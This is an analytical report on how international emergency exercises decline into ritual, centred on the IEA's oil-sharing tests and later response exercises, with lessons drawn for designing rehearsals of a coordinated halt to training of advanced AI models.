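# How international emergency exercises turn into routine, and what would keep AI halt exercises useful

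## What emergency exercises are for and how they lose their value

A standby regime is an international arrangement that stays inactive until governments or an international agency activate it in an emergency. Members agree beforehand on who declares the emergency, who must notify whom, and what each will contribute. Years can pass between activations. Meanwhile, officials change jobs, phone numbers go out of date, ministries replace their software, and nobody learns whether the arrangement still works. The usual remedy is an exercise, a planned rehearsal in which organisers invent an emergency (the scenario) and participants respond to it.

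Three such regimes are old enough to have exercise histories worth studying. Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, to deal with sudden losses of oil supply. Its Governing Board, which includes all member governments, decides on a collective response. Members that are net importers must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of their net imports. In a crisis, members release stocks or cut demand.

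The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the system that two 1986 conventions created after the Chernobyl accident. The state where a radiation accident happens must promptly notify the IAEA and the countries that the release may reach, which sets the system in motion. Any party in trouble can ask for assistance, and parties that receive a request must reply quickly but don't have to provide help. Each party must also keep a contact point that answers at any hour.

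The World Health Organization (WHO) administers the International Health Regulations, binding rules on the international spread of disease. The WHO's Director-General declares a public health emergency of international concern after consulting a committee of experts. States must report a potentially serious event within 24 hours of assessing it and maintain the surveillance and response capacities listed in the regulations.

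In an AI halt, several states or developers would order or agree on a coordinated stop to training the most capable AI models. A halt would need a standby regime too. That regime would start with no past emergencies to learn from, so exercises would have to supply nearly all the evidence about whether it worked.

### The kinds of exercise

The smallest kind of exercise is the drill, which WHO's manual on simulation exercises (2017) defines as a supervised activity that tests or trains a single function. A communication drill tests the message chain. Organisers send a message to every contact point (the office each state names to receive and answer emergency messages) and time the replies.

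A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which people in a room talk through what they would do, usually without much stress. It is the only kind of exercise that needs no existing plan. In a functional exercise, people do their jobs under time pressure in response to simulated events, so that organisers can watch several parts of the plan working together. In a full-scale exercise, several agencies also send real people and equipment into the field. *Exercise Descriptions*, by the American emergency agency FEMA, distinguishes discussions from drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises, in which participants actually respond, for example by starting communications or mobilising staff.

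The choice of exercise limits what people can learn from it. A tabletop exercise can show that two ministries each believe the other one decides, but not that nobody answers the phone, which a cheap drill shows in minutes.

Organisers run the larger exercises using injects, scripted pieces of news that are each meant to prompt a particular response, and schedule them in a timed matrix. The script keeps the exercise orderly, but after a few exercises on the same pattern, regular participants know roughly what comes next and prepare for it, an effect called preconditioning.

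### Test and training

Emergency exercises both test whether a system works and train people in its procedures. A 2023 edition of WHO's staff manual allows for exercises that evaluate capabilities as well as scenario-based training in new procedures. The two purposes call for different exercise designs, because good training lets people practice the right steps until they know them, while a good test gives the weak part of the system a fair chance to fail.

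*Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness (or Pretending)*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes preparations at an American nuclear plant that did not deliver the performance the plant wanted. Operators rehearsed a task on a simulator while peer checkers and supervisors stood by to catch mistakes. The session was sound practice for the operators, but it was worthless as a test of the checkers because the operators made no mistakes, so an inattentive checker would have done equally well. If the organisers had told one operator to make a deliberate mistake, the session would have tested the checkers too.

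Some invented figures make the point general. Suppose an organiser puts the chance that a country's contact point has nobody on duty at night at 30 percent. A drill at eleven on a Tuesday morning, with a week's notice, will get its reply whether or not the fault exists, so after the reply the chance is still 30 percent. Now suppose the message goes out unannounced at three on a Sunday morning. A staffed office always answers; an unstaffed one answers, say, one time in ten, because somebody happens to have the phone at hand. By Bayes' rule the chance of the fault after a reply is

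(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.04,

or about 4 percent. Both drills went smoothly and only the second was evidence of anything. What counts is how much less likely a smooth run would be if the fault were there, and in the Tuesday drill it was no less likely at all.

This suggests starting the design of an exercise with the faults it should expose. *Preparedness Exercises 2.0*, an article on exercise design, borrows from engineering and treats a response operation as a system with failure modes, which are specific ways it could break down. An organiser who has a list of these can check which failure each inject would expose.

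### Ritualization, decay and four signs of them

Ritualization happens when organisers stop holding exercises to find faults and instead hold them for their own sake or to show readiness. Decay is a decline in a programme's ability to find faults and get them corrected. The two usually occur together, but a programme can decay because its budget shrank, even if everyone still wanted to find faults. A programme that was ceremonial from its first year can't decay, because it never had that ability to lose.

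The number of faults found per exercise is a poor measure of decay, because it falls both when the exercises get worse and when the system gets better. Four indirect signs are more useful, although each can have an innocent cause, and each count can also show that a programme is doing well.

**Token or falling participation.** Participation is token when it leaves out the people, powers or resources that a real emergency would require. An outsider can count the share of members that join, the rank of those who attend, and how often someone present could lawfully give the order the scenario calls for. These measures can also drop for other reasons. A real crisis may have kept senior people away, or a ministry may have chosen to send deputies because they will be on duty if something happens at night. The share of members taking part also falls when new members join a regime before they have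 staff to spare for exercises.

**Scenarios that avoid awkward questions.** Where organisers publish an exercise's inject matrix (its list of scripted events), readers can count how many events involve a member refusing to share, the main communication channel failing, or someone having to make a choice that others will resent. They can also count how often the same hazard and hour of day recur. Repetition can be reasonable. WHO tells planners to start from a risk assessment of the emergencies a country is most likely to face and to keep the scope modest, so a planner who follows that advice may well run the same influenza outbreak three times.

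**Results kept private.** This sign is easy to measure by the share of exercises with a published report, the delay before publication, and whether the report names who failed at what. It also has the strongest innocent explanation of the four signs, since people admit mistakes more readily in a closed room, and a public list of contact points that do not answer would help anyone planning an attack. But WHO's case for exercises under the Health Regulations includes transparent and timely reporting, as a basis for trust and mutual accountability between states. Secrecy also hides the evidence on the other three signs, so a private programme may be working well without outsiders being able to tell.

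**Recommendations not carried out.** The recommendations in an after-action report should go into an action plan, which by WHO's definition has deadlines, responsible officers and often costs. Reviewers can then count how many recommendations have an owner and a deadline, what share have been closed, and how many reappear in the next report. The strictest measure, verified closure, counts a recommendation as carried out only after a later test has shown that the fault is gone. *Lessons We Don't Learn* (Donahue and Tuohy, 2006) found that responders identify lessons fairly easily but have much more trouble learning them, though it describes the evidence for repeated mistakes as anecdotal. A recommendation may also stay open because it cost too much for the risk it addressed, needed a new law, or was wrong. A perfect closure rate also deserves some suspicion, because an organization can reach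 one by recommending only what is easy to do.

### Why organisations might keep exercises that find nothing

Three theories may help explain why governments would keep paying for exercises that had stopped finding faults. The oldest is about organisations in general. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations adopt many of their offices, programmes and procedures because society expects a competent organisation to have them, whether or not they help with the work. Having them brings legitimacy and money and protects against charges of negligence. A firm needs No Smoking signs for this reason, even if nobody enforces them.

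Such structures often fit the practical work badly, and close inspection would record the mismatch. The argument continues that organisations therefore decouple the two by keeping the formal structure without letting it govern the work, while everyone assumes that everyone else is acting competently and in good faith. Information about results tends to disappear (hospitals "treat, not cure, patients"), and inspection becomes a ceremony because it would otherwise undermine the assumption of good faith. Governments, boards and accrediting bodies could insist on close inspection, but they mostly prefer not to.

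Meyer and Rowan placed organisations on a range from producers whose output customers can easily judge to bodies such as schools, whose output is hard to appraise. A standby regime belongs near the schools, since its output is a response that almost never happens. An exercise has an odd position in this theory because it is both something a responsible organisation is expected to have and an inspection of that organisation. One would therefore expect exercises to continue on schedule whatever they find, reports to dwell on how many people took part, and members and secretariat to spare each other embarrassment. Meyer and Rowan also noticed that American federal authorities mostly evaluated programmes they did not fully control, which suggests that an international secretariat will be keener to evaluate its members than itself.

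Meyer and Rowan expected organisations that rely on evaluation to justify their support to be less likely to survive. A programme that grades its members by name, publishes the failures and still keeps its funding and members for many years would count against their theory. They did not regard ceremony as fraud, since displays of confidence can commit people to making things work behind the scenes, and they took no position on whether loosely coupled organisations do worse overall. A dull annual drill that keeps forty officials acquainted might be worth its modest cost even if it never finds a fault.

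The sociologist Lee Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) examines plans for disasters that nobody has experience of handling. It calls many of them "fantasy documents", meaning plans that have no real chance of working but reassure people that somebody is in control. Before the *Exxon Valdez* tanker ran aground in Alaska's Prince William Sound, the organisations there had the cleanup plans that the rules required. But the sound had never had a spill that large, and the accepted approach was based on guesses from smaller cleanups, most of which had failed. The United States Postal Service had a plan for delivering mail after a nuclear war, with lines of succession and means of transport, but members of Congress questioned whether anyone would be left to write letters.

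According to the organisational sociologist Guillén (2001), who reviewed the book, its main contribution is to show how planners make uncertainty look like acceptable risk. They do this by likening a rare disaster to a common one. Electrical utilities know a great deal about storms, so they model their plans for reactor accidents on their storm plans. Such plans come out of conflicts among regulators, courts, local governments, protest groups and the press, and are not the work of cunning executives alone.

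If Clarke's account applies to exercises, we would expect those for unprecedented emergencies to use scenarios that resemble smaller, more familiar events and to show the plan working. We would also expect their intended audience to be people who aren't taking part. WHO's 2017 manual openly lists winning public recognition and trust among nine things that exercises can do, but this is weak support because most of the other eight concern finding weaknesses or improving the response. It would count against Clarke's account if, after an exercise for an unprecedented emergency, the organisers said publicly that the plan could not work and then reduced their promises to what they could keep.

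It is unclear how widely the idea applies. When BP's well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, Grist (2010) interviewed Clarke and reported that the label fitted most corporate contingency plans. But the book rests on a dozen or so cases, including disasters in which realistic planning did reduce the harm. Guillén also noted that Clarke wavers on whether fantasy plans are harmful or merely have no effect. In some parts of the book, organisations write them and carry on as before, but towards the end, organisations become less vigilant because they believe they have a plan. A ritual exercise would be worse than no exercise if it reduced vigilance in the same way. Guillén suspected that fantasy plans are harmful but thought the book had not settled the question.

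The political scientist Thomas Birkland applied Clarke's phrase "fantasy documents" to the reports officials write after disasters. In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009), he argued that these "lessons learned" reports often have little to do with the real causes of a disaster. Officials produce them to prove that somebody in authority has done something. Because it is hard to test whether anyone has learned anything, people generally ignore the reports once they are published.

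Birkland's 2013 summary, *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, sorts the aftermath of disasters into five patterns. In the first three, governments change policy at once with little attempt to learn, hold a plainly incomplete investigation, or make changes that bear little relation to what the investigators recommended. Reports from these three are the fantasy kind. In the fourth, a careful investigation leads to no change because of cost, delay or political opposition. That is a failure, but it doesn't show that the report was a fantasy. Only the fifth pattern combines careful investigation with a matching reform, as when the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 got NASA to inspect heat shields much more closely.

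Birkland wrote about real disasters, so his theory may not fully apply to exercises. Reports matter at least as much in exercises, where Nordström and Johansson (2019) observe that the main output is usually an evaluator's report. But there is much less public pressure to be seen doing something, since few people know that the exercise took place. If the theory does apply, we would expect recommendations to be general, to favour what the report writers already wanted, and to reappear in later reports without anyone remarking on the repetition. Birkland's explanation also depends on the difficulty of testing whether learning has happened. Exercises remove that difficulty, because an organiser can stage the same fault again the following year. If a programme regularly did this and its participants then handled the fault correctly without being warned, that would be strong evidence that its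 reports were not fantasy documents.

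## The IEA: from contested oil-sharing tests to training workshops

The IEA held its first exercise in 1976, two years after its founding, and its early exercises left an unusually detailed record. Members of the United States Congress repeatedly asked their auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to examine how the United States took part. GAO's staff sat in on planning meetings, watched the tests and read internal memoranda. Their reports explain in detail why the United States wanted an easier test, but cover the other members' motives much less.

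### How oil sharing was meant to work

The 1974 agreement that founded the IEA includes an Emergency Sharing System, under which members divide the available oil in a severe shortage. According to the IEA's official history, published in the mid-1990s, a shortage is severe enough when members together lose, or can expect to lose, at least 7 percent of their normal supply. Each member must then cut its oil consumption by 7 percent, or by 10 percent if the group's loss reaches 12 percent. If a single member loses more than 7 percent of its normal consumption, the others must help it even when the group as a whole is well supplied.

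The founders wanted to keep politics out of the decision to start emergency measures. In the 1973–74 crisis, any member of the OECD, the organisation of industrial countries, could have blocked a joint response. The agreement therefore leaves the first step to the IEA's permanent staff, the Secretariat, who declare whether the shortage has crossed the threshold. Governments can overrule the staff only if about three-quarters of the members, holding at least 60 percent of the votes, agree. Otherwise the measures begin within 24 days.

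The Secretariat then works out each member's supply right, which is the amount of oil it may have:

supply right = normal consumption − required cut in demand − required use of emergency stocks

For example, a country that normally consumes 100 units of oil a day must save 7 units and take, say, 8 from its stocks, so its supply right is 85. If its own production and imports provide 80, it has an allocation right, and the other members owe it 5 units. If they provide 92, it has an allocation obligation and must pass on 7.

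Oil companies move the oil, and they start by rearranging their own deliveries as they see fit. Once a month, the Secretariat calculates the remaining imbalances, and companies make voluntary offers to supply or receive particular cargoes. A group of industry experts in Paris helps match these offers. If a country still has not met its obligation, the IEA tells its government to issue a mandatory supply order, which compels a company to ship oil abroad. The amounts would probably be small. Mendelowitz (1988), in *Renewal of Authorities for U.S. Participation in the International Energy Program*, cited one analyst's estimate, based on the early tests, that reallocation would involve no more than 5 percent of normal oil trade.

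When the IEA began, the international oil companies warned that they would not volunteer oil unless their domestic competitors gave up a proportionate amount. Most member countries therefore set up domestic fair-sharing schemes. The United States had relied on its general oil controls instead, but it abolished them in 1981 and did not replace them.

No emergency has ever activated the oil-sharing system, so anything known about how it would work comes from tests. Members did not use it in the oil crisis of 1979–81, and in the Gulf crisis of 1990–91 they improvised a response from stock releases and cuts in demand. The IEA's page *Oil security and emergency response* lists six collective actions since the agency's founding: one each in 1991, 2005 and 2011, two in 2022, and one in March 2026. In these actions, members mainly sold emergency stocks into the market and did not divide up cargoes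 among countries.

### Seven tests between 1976 and 1992

The IEA ran seven Allocation Systems Tests. Its official history and an entry it supplied for the OECD's *Compendium of International Organisations' Practices* both give this number and the dates of the first and last tests.

| Test | Date | Main purpose or new element |
|---|---|---|
| First | October–November 1976 | Flow of data, calculation of supply rights |
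| Second | Spring 1978 | First full-scale test with governments, companies and Secretariat |
| Third | Autumn 1980 | National emergency organisations, communications, data processing |
| Fourth | May–June 1983 | Fullest possible involvement of national emergency organisations |
| Fifth | September–November 1985 | Training in international procedures |
| Sixth | 1988 | All stages of voluntary offers, with some pricing elements |
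| Seventh | 1992 | Real data from the Gulf crisis, training of new industry experts |

The first test was limited. It ran in Paris from 4 October to 18 November 1976 and mainly assessed the data rules and the proposed emergency organisation (GAO, *U.S. Oil Companies' Involvement in the International Energy Program*, 1977). Nineteen countries took part in the second (Lefeldt, *An emergency supply test for another oil crisis*, 1979).

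The later tests ran for up to two months, and industry experts moved to Paris to match cargoes as they would in a real shortage. But the tests did not divert any oil or leave drivers without petrol. The first four also started from the assumption that members had already agreed to act, so they provided no evidence on whether governments would let the Secretariat's decision stand.

The tests found faults in the oil-sharing system. After the third test, GAO reported in 1981 that the system had errors in its data, lacked a complete way to settle price disputes, and gave a misleading picture of emergency reserves. It thought these problems raised serious questions about whether the system could work.

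### The fourth test embarrasses the United States

Price dominated the 17 months of preparation for the fourth test. The sharing system entitles members to oil but does not set its price, so the two companies in each matched deal must agree on one. After the third test, all members agreed to consider including these negotiations, to learn whether disagreements would delay or prevent deliveries. GAO's *Determination of Oil Price in the International Emergency Sharing System*, published in November 1982, still called the matter unresolved six months before the test began.

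GAO's *Assessment of U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency's Fourth Test* (1983) describes the disagreement over including price. The United States, West Germany and several large oil companies came to oppose it. They argued that behaviour in response to invented prices would teach nothing about a real emergency, and the American delegation feared that the test might set false standards for what oil should cost. Supporters asked why companies should behave less realistically over price than over everything else in the test. Nobody found a method that both sides would accept, so members left price out of the international simulation, though countries could use it in their domestic exercises.

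All 21 members took part. In the scenario, a partial blockage of the Strait of Hormuz halved supplies from the Persian Gulf, and sabotage cut Nigeria's supplies by three-quarters. The members together lost 16 percent of their oil, or about 4.9 million barrels a day, a much larger disruption than any they had experienced. Under the calculations, twelve members had to supply the other nine, and the United States had the largest obligation.

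The American government used the test to try out its policy of leaving shortages to the market. The Department of Energy assumed that the price of oil would rise from $38 to $98 a barrel within two months and that Americans would respond by cutting consumption by exactly the required 2.4 million barrels a day. It also assumed that nobody would hoard oil. It forecast that national output would be 5 to 6 percent lower for the rest of the year and unemployment 2 percentage points higher. The department released nothing from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock, and at first kept filling it.

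Several state and congressional participants criticised this. Two weeks into the test, the department stopped most of the filling by assuming that suppliers had declared themselves unable to honour their contracts. More than two-thirds of the affected oil came from the United Kingdom, an ally whose production the scenario had left unchanged, and the British government refused to change its figures to match. The assumption cut the American obligation from 6.8 to 3.1 million tonnes, which some IEA officials and observers suspected was its purpose.

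American companies then offered 8.1 million tonnes, and the department concluded that voluntary programmes worked. GAO found that nearly two-thirds of the oil came from non-reporting companies, firms outside the group of major oil companies that regularly work with the IEA. The department had written to these firms less than two weeks before the test and had not told them to reduce their own supplies in line with the scenario before deciding what they could spare. One firm offered more oil than the entire American obligation, and more than it had imported into the United States in all of 1981. The major companies' offers were also less reassuring than they looked, because 88 percent of their net total came from companies that had asked for fair sharing or had assumed it was in place.

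The management was poor too. The official who ran the American effort day to day admitted not reading the test guide until after the test began. Offices within the government disagreed before and during the test about what the country had promised the IEA. Representatives of ten states, playing themselves, mostly disputed that the market would adjust quickly and smoothly. They and the National Governors' Association simulated passing a bill to help states with the economic damage.

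Afterwards, the Secretariat and other members raised their concerns directly with the American government. Several groups that assessed the test concluded that relying on unrestrained price rises was inconsistent with a member's commitment to the IEA.

The same record also shows that a test could be useful. The *Appraisal report of the International Energy Agency Fourth Allocation Systems Test (AST-4)* called the test "most beneficial" for the American emergency organisation, partly because it had revealed problems that would otherwise have been less visible. Members corrected some problems quickly. GAO's *Status of U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency's Emergency Sharing System* (1985) reported that in December 1983 they adopted a more flexible pricing standard, which made companies more likely to take part. Mendelowitz explained that, until then, the IEA's emergency manual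 had contradicted the agency's founding agreement about which prices counted.

In February 1984, the United States announced that it would ordinarily release large amounts from its reserve early in a severe shortage. The test had contributed to this change, because criticism of the American performance led the IEA to review members' emergency programmes, and the United States clarified its policy during that review. But the United States still had no fair-sharing scheme, and the IEA still had no binding way to settle price disputes. The data also still contained large discrepancies, and the IEA said the countries responsible had not tried hard enough during the test to resolve the problems it had pointed out to them.

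### How members narrowed the fifth test

In *Preparing for the next energy crisis* (1984), the House Committee on Government Operations recommended that the next test involve more states, companies and federal agencies, cover the domestic effects of a shortage, and try out either fair sharing or supply orders. GAO's *International Energy Agency* (1987) documents how the administration moved in the opposite direction.

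Internal papers from the energy and state departments concluded that the fourth test had strained relationships and become a politicised examination of members' policies. In September 1984, the United States told the Secretariat it doubted whether any test could measure how well emergency policies worked. The following January, a senior energy official said the country wanted to keep all policy issues out of the fifth test because people had drawn misleading conclusions from the fourth. The United States proposed that the test serve only to train staff in the essential international procedures of reporting data, calculating rights and obligations, and matching offers.

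According to a briefing memorandum for the Deputy Secretary of Energy, one American objective for the fourth test, AST-4, was to "minimize AST-4 controversy that could threaten policies" on the petroleum reserve, the free market and a new agreement on stocks. Several energy officials, however, told GAO that avoiding controversy was not an objective. Members had reached the stocks agreement in July 1984, and it provided for early coordinated releases in smaller disruptions. The United States wanted other members to hold and use more stocks and rely less on sharing, and it feared that another quarrel would set this back. A State Department official said the country also wanted to perform well and show that it was a credible partner.

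The memorandum is unusually direct evidence of ritualization because it treats a test's findings as a danger to policy. But vanity was not the only motive. Stock releases became the IEA's main response to emergencies, so a diplomat in 1984 could reasonably have thought them more important than a better test of oil sharing.

Members spent a year and a half designing the test and dropped several of the hardest elements. The Secretariat had proposed a common set of simulated prices so that all countries could test their price controls and methods of reducing demand. The United States opposed it, fearing that the chosen price would be too low to reduce American consumption enough. Oil companies strongly objected to mock price negotiations, and members dropped those too. The Secretariat also suggested simulating the weeks before the sharing system starts, when governments must judge how serious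 a shortage is and whether to release stocks. No test had ever covered these decisions. The United States first encouraged the idea but then opposed it, and the Secretariat dropped it.

The argument over mandatory supply orders is the most revealing. The Secretariat wanted to require some countries to issue them, to learn whether governments were prepared to do it. Energy department analysts initially liked the idea because their staff needed the practice. The department's lawyers objected, partly because existing regulations let a company escape an order by refusing to agree on a price, and partly because a close look at the subject might lead to an unwelcome discussion of fair sharing. The department thus already knew of a serious fault in its last line of defence and opposed an examination that would have exposed it. The United States took the lawyers' advice, and members made issuing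 the orders optional.

GAO found that the country had no standby system for issuing such orders. Some ways of choosing which companies would receive them would have taken up to two months to set up. Officials replied that nobody would need an order for at least the first two or three months of an emergency, and that preparing for such an unlikely event cost money at a time of budget cuts.

In December 1984, the United States went further and proposed rules under which almost nothing could go wrong. Every country would assume that it had cut its consumption to the permitted level, without explaining how. Nobody could add to stocks or draw on them. Companies would put all their surplus oil into a common pool, labelled as having no present destination, and the Paris experts would distribute it. No country would then have had an obligation to supply oil, so neither fair sharing nor supply orders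 would have come up. American officials openly explained that nobody could draw policy conclusions from an obviously artificial test.

All the other governments and most of the companies objected. They said the rules contradicted the founding agreement and could embarrass governments that had spent money on emergency reserves. They thought the rules were so mechanical that companies might lose interest in taking part. They also considered the rules a step backwards, since each test was supposed to improve on the last. Two governments said they could not run their planned domestic tests under such rules.

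The compromise of February 1985 let countries draw on stocks and test their own programmes if they wished, but the United States got most of what it wanted. It did not have to justify how it reduced demand, and it could set its own domestic rules so that fair sharing and supply orders would almost certainly be unnecessary. The table compares the result with the fourth test.

| Element | Fourth test, 1983 | Fifth test, 1985 |
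|---|---|---|
| Domestic emergency procedures | Expected of every country | Optional |
| Reducing demand | Countries explained how they did it | No explanation required |
| Large non-reporting companies | Direct involvement expected | Governments could simulate them |
| American states | Ten took an active part | Observers only |
| American non-reporting companies | 27 offered oil | Observers only |
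| Supply data | Corrected before the test | Errors left in |
| Matched offers | All assumed to go ahead | Some cancelled arbitrarily |

The last two rows show that the fifth test was harder in some respects. Leaving errors in the data gave participants practice with the kind of figures they would receive in a crisis. The organisers also cancelled 24 deals after the companies' offers had been matched, which forced the experts to find new destinations for about 11 million barrels in two and a half days. The United States supported both changes. Its energy statisticians had even proposed that companies report data for eleven months without knowing which month the test would use, but the proposal came too late for members to consider.

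### What the observers missed

The Department of Energy decided who would take part on the American side, and the IEA's rules allowed it to include far more people than it did. California asked for an active role, saying that earlier tests had improved its emergency plans. The department's planners worried that involving the states would create extra work, and that the states would turn attention to domestic policy and argue with the federal government. They offered the states briefings and status reports instead. Kansas told GAO that the department had promised the states less input than before, and added, "you kept your word; our input was zero." Twenty-three states and the District of Columbia accepted observer status, but only four representatives came to the final debriefing.

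The department said there were too many non-reporting companies to train and picking a few would be unfair to the rest. GAO found that 28 of the non-reporting companies, together with the 17 major companies, accounted for 98 percent of American crude oil imports. The department had drafted a letter in September 1984 urging these companies to participate, but never sent it.

Instead, department staff invented the companies' cargoes. Some ships took up to six weeks on voyages that should have taken 10 to 14 days, and the experts in Paris could not work out where they were supposed to be in the meantime. More seriously, leaving out the non-reporting companies meant the test could not show whether they had learned to make usable offers. These companies produced about half of American oil, and many of their offers in the fourth test had been faulty.

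This is token participation, at least within the United States. Several other governments did involve their non-reporting companies. The number of member countries taking part did not fall, so counting countries would not have revealed the token participation.

### Can an exercise simulate a market?

The United States officially argued for a narrower test on the grounds that nobody can simulate market psychology. Drivers don't queue for petrol and traders don't panic over an imaginary shortage, and the company officials who would decide whether to give up oil in a real crisis don't attend tests. A government that relies on prices to reduce demand therefore has nothing to rehearse, and an artificial test could make a sound policy look bad. The United States thought the IEA's regular reviews of each country's emergency programme were a better place to examine policy.

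GAO called this "an oversimplification". It agreed that a test could not fully capture how a market-based policy would work, since no consumer would face a real price increase. But it noted that market surveys and war games routinely study people's reactions in artificial settings. Energy officials answered that doing this properly took careful preparation and money, which other members would not provide. GAO also noted that economic models could estimate the damage from a shortage, as the department's own models had done in 1983. Its best argument was that a policy depends on procedures, which can be tested without simulating panic or other psychological reactions. For example, a test can check whether officials know which companies to send a supply order to and whether the order is legally enforceable.

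Other members' behaviour under the same rules supports GAO's argument and shows that the omissions were largely a choice. At least 13 countries simulated public information campaigns, at least five simulated fair sharing and three simulated price increases. Sweden issued a mock supply order. Australia, which also has a federal government, brought in its state officials.

The American position is stronger on price than on these procedures, because when organisers choose a price in advance, the exercise mostly tests their own model. The United States also continued some testing of its own. Shortly after the fifth test, it held a trial auction of oil from its reserve and awarded contracts for about a million barrels. It probably learned more about that procedure from real bids in a small auction than it would have from simulated ones.

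### Why nearly everyone called the fifth test a success

The experts in Paris received 757 offers and redirected about 195 million barrels on paper, more than in any previous test and more than a real emergency might require. In earlier tests they had to press companies repeatedly for enough oil, but this time they had too much and sent a substantial part of it back.

American rules produced the surplus. The Department of Energy told companies not to build up stocks faster than normal and to offer any excess to the IEA. The offers were called voluntary, but companies had to make them. In a real emergency, the department would have had no legal power to forbid stockbuilding, and frightened companies tend to hoard. The rules also left the United States entitled to receive about half a million barrels a day, even though it was supplying 1.2 million to others.

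The test's objective was training, and nearly all participants reasonably concluded that the test had met it. GAO agreed that the test went well as training and that the United States generally performed well within the test's design. Staff learned the procedures, the data transmission worked, and a new computer system let fewer people handle more offers. Among the countries, only Italy expressed general dissatisfaction, because leaving out price had made the test unrealistic.

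The test also revealed technical faults. Companies had offered crude oil of a type the intended recipients could not use, and the monthly calculations did not suit countries that imported oil from nearby. Seven countries complained that trading partners were still reporting different figures for the same shipments. Depending on whose figures the Secretariat accepted, some members would have switched from receiving oil to owing it. Data errors had also come up in 1981 and 1983, so the recommendation to fix them was a recurring one. The discrepancies had become somewhat smaller, though, and members had introduced a new procedure for resolving them.

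The Standing Group on Emergency Questions, the committee of member governments that oversees emergency matters, reported afterwards that the test had again shown that the system could handle a large disruption effectively and equitably. By the standard set out earlier for smooth drills, the test was weak evidence for that claim, because it would probably have gone just as smoothly if companies had been unwilling to share oil or governments unable to make them. The United States had arranged its own part so that the difficult situations would not arise, and it had argued for months that nobody should draw conclusions about real emergencies from the test.

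GAO also checked the House committee's recommendations and found that, of the ten items it counted, the Department of Energy had carried out two, attempted one and declined seven. The department had settled disputes within the government before the test and made sure that officials knew the procedures, both of which made the American performance smoother. It declined to broaden the test or to try out fair sharing and supply orders, changes that would have made the test more likely to reveal problems.

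### The tests recover, and then end

The tests declined steadily until 1985, but the next two showed signs of a healthy programme. In its appraisal of the fifth test, the Secretariat recommended more comprehensive tests, possibly with company negotiations, and members partly followed this advice. The sixth test, in 1988, covered every stage of the voluntary offers, kept the arbitrary cancellations and included some pricing elements, which members had failed to agree on five years earlier. The seventh, in 1992, used the actual figures that countries and companies had submitted during the Gulf crisis. Its recommendations became an action programme, which the Governing Board endorsed, and the IEA then completely revised its operating manuals. This evidence comes from the IEA's own history, and this report has no outside scrutiny of the last two tests comparable to GAO's of the fourth and fifth.

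By then, the members' plans had moved away from oil sharing. The 1984 stocks agreement had created a second emergency procedure, based on coordinated stock releases, and the IEA tested it separately in early 1988. The agency's history calls this test "more of a textbook exercise". No oil companies took part, and participants worked through administrative and legal steps without simulating the consultations in which governments would decide whether to act. The IEA planned another test for the early 1990s, but members considered that their response to the Gulf crisis had tested the procedure well enough, and they rescheduled the test for 1995.

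The IEA says it ended the allocation tests because they took many weeks, cost members and companies a great deal, and rehearsed a system that members no longer expected to use first. This is a good reason, since continuing such elaborate tests of a fallback procedure would itself have been a kind of ritual. But the sharing obligations remained in the founding agreement after the IEA stopped rehearsing them.

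### The Emergency Response Exercises since 2002

The successor, the Emergency Response Exercise, has two parts. In the Exercise in Capitals, officials stay at their desks and respond by email, which tests whether countries can communicate and supply emergency data. This is a sensible test, given the trouble with data in the 1980s. In the Main Exercise, delegates spend two days in Paris, where they learn how the oil market works and practise carrying out an initial plan for a coordinated response.

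The Paris part is a training workshop built around a discussion led by an independent expert, typically retired from the oil industry. A film company makes videos of the invented disruption with IEA staff as actors, and experienced delegates lead small groups that include newly hired officials. The IEA says each part tests an aspect of the response system, but it describes the Paris part as training to familiarise participants with the system and with risks to the market. Officials need this training because they change jobs and real releases are rare. But a two-day discussion cannot show whether a government could get oil out of its tanks on time, or whether ministers would agree to a release that was unpopular at home.

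Senior delegates from member countries and the industry's advisory board guide the design of each exercise. The people whose performance an exercise might expose therefore have a say in what it covers, and a similar arrangement let the United States narrow the fifth test. There is no evidence that anyone has used this influence to avoid awkward subjects since 2002, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out if they had.

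The IEA reports that all members generally take part in the exercises, although no binding rule requires them to. In 2018 all of them attended, along with the European Commission and delegates from Chile, Mexico, China, India, Indonesia, Morocco and Thailand. Including large oil consumers from outside the membership makes the exercise more useful, because a stock release achieves less if those countries are hoarding at the same time. These attendance figures do not cover how senior the delegates were or whether any of them could have authorised a release.

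Much less is public about results. Participants fill in a survey, the Secretariat reports to the Standing Group, and the Standing Group reaches its conclusions in confidential meetings. The IEA says it takes these conclusions into account when designing the next exercise. The 2018 press release it links to advertises the "broadest ever participation". The allocation tests were not especially open either, since their appraisals also went to the Standing Group and the Governing Board. Outsiders know about their faults mainly because an auditor with access to the meetings published what it found, and no comparable reports cover the newer exercises. The public record therefore does not show whether the workshops find more or fewer faults than the old tests did.

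Other checks may make up for some of this. The IEA peer-reviews each member's stockholding and emergency policies every five years, and in 1984 the United States wanted policy examined in roughly this kind of forum. The IEA has also held joint exercises with Thailand in 2009, India in 2012 and China in 2015, and taken part in regional exercises in Asia, Latin America and central Europe.

The schedule of the exercises is easier to check than their results. The IEA says it has held them every two years since 2002, but its public page gives no dates for individual exercises. The ninth took place in June 2018, which fits the claim, since nine exercises at two-year intervals from 2002 would end in 2018. The undated ones presumably fell in the even years from 2004 to 2016. But the tenth did not take place until November 2024, almost six and a half years after the ninth, whereas a two-year schedule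 would have included exercises in 2020 and 2022.

There are reasonable excuses for both. The IEA postponed the 2020 exercise because of the pandemic. In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, members carried out two real stock releases, which tested more than a workshop could and kept the same officials busy. The IEA had reasoned the same way after the Gulf crisis. But the Exercise in Capitals runs entirely by email, so travel restrictions alone need not have stopped it. Neither event explains why nothing took place in 2023. Officials who joined after the 2022 releases could have gone until November 2024 without taking part in a rehearsal or a real release.

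The tenth exercise was the last known rehearsal before 11 March 2026, when members announced a release of 400 million barrels, the largest in the IEA's history. It took place 16 months before that announcement. A two-year schedule would have put the eleventh in about November 2026. The IEA has updated its emergency response page since the March release, and the page does not mention an eleventh exercise. This is only weak evidence that none has been held, because the page does not date the first ten either.

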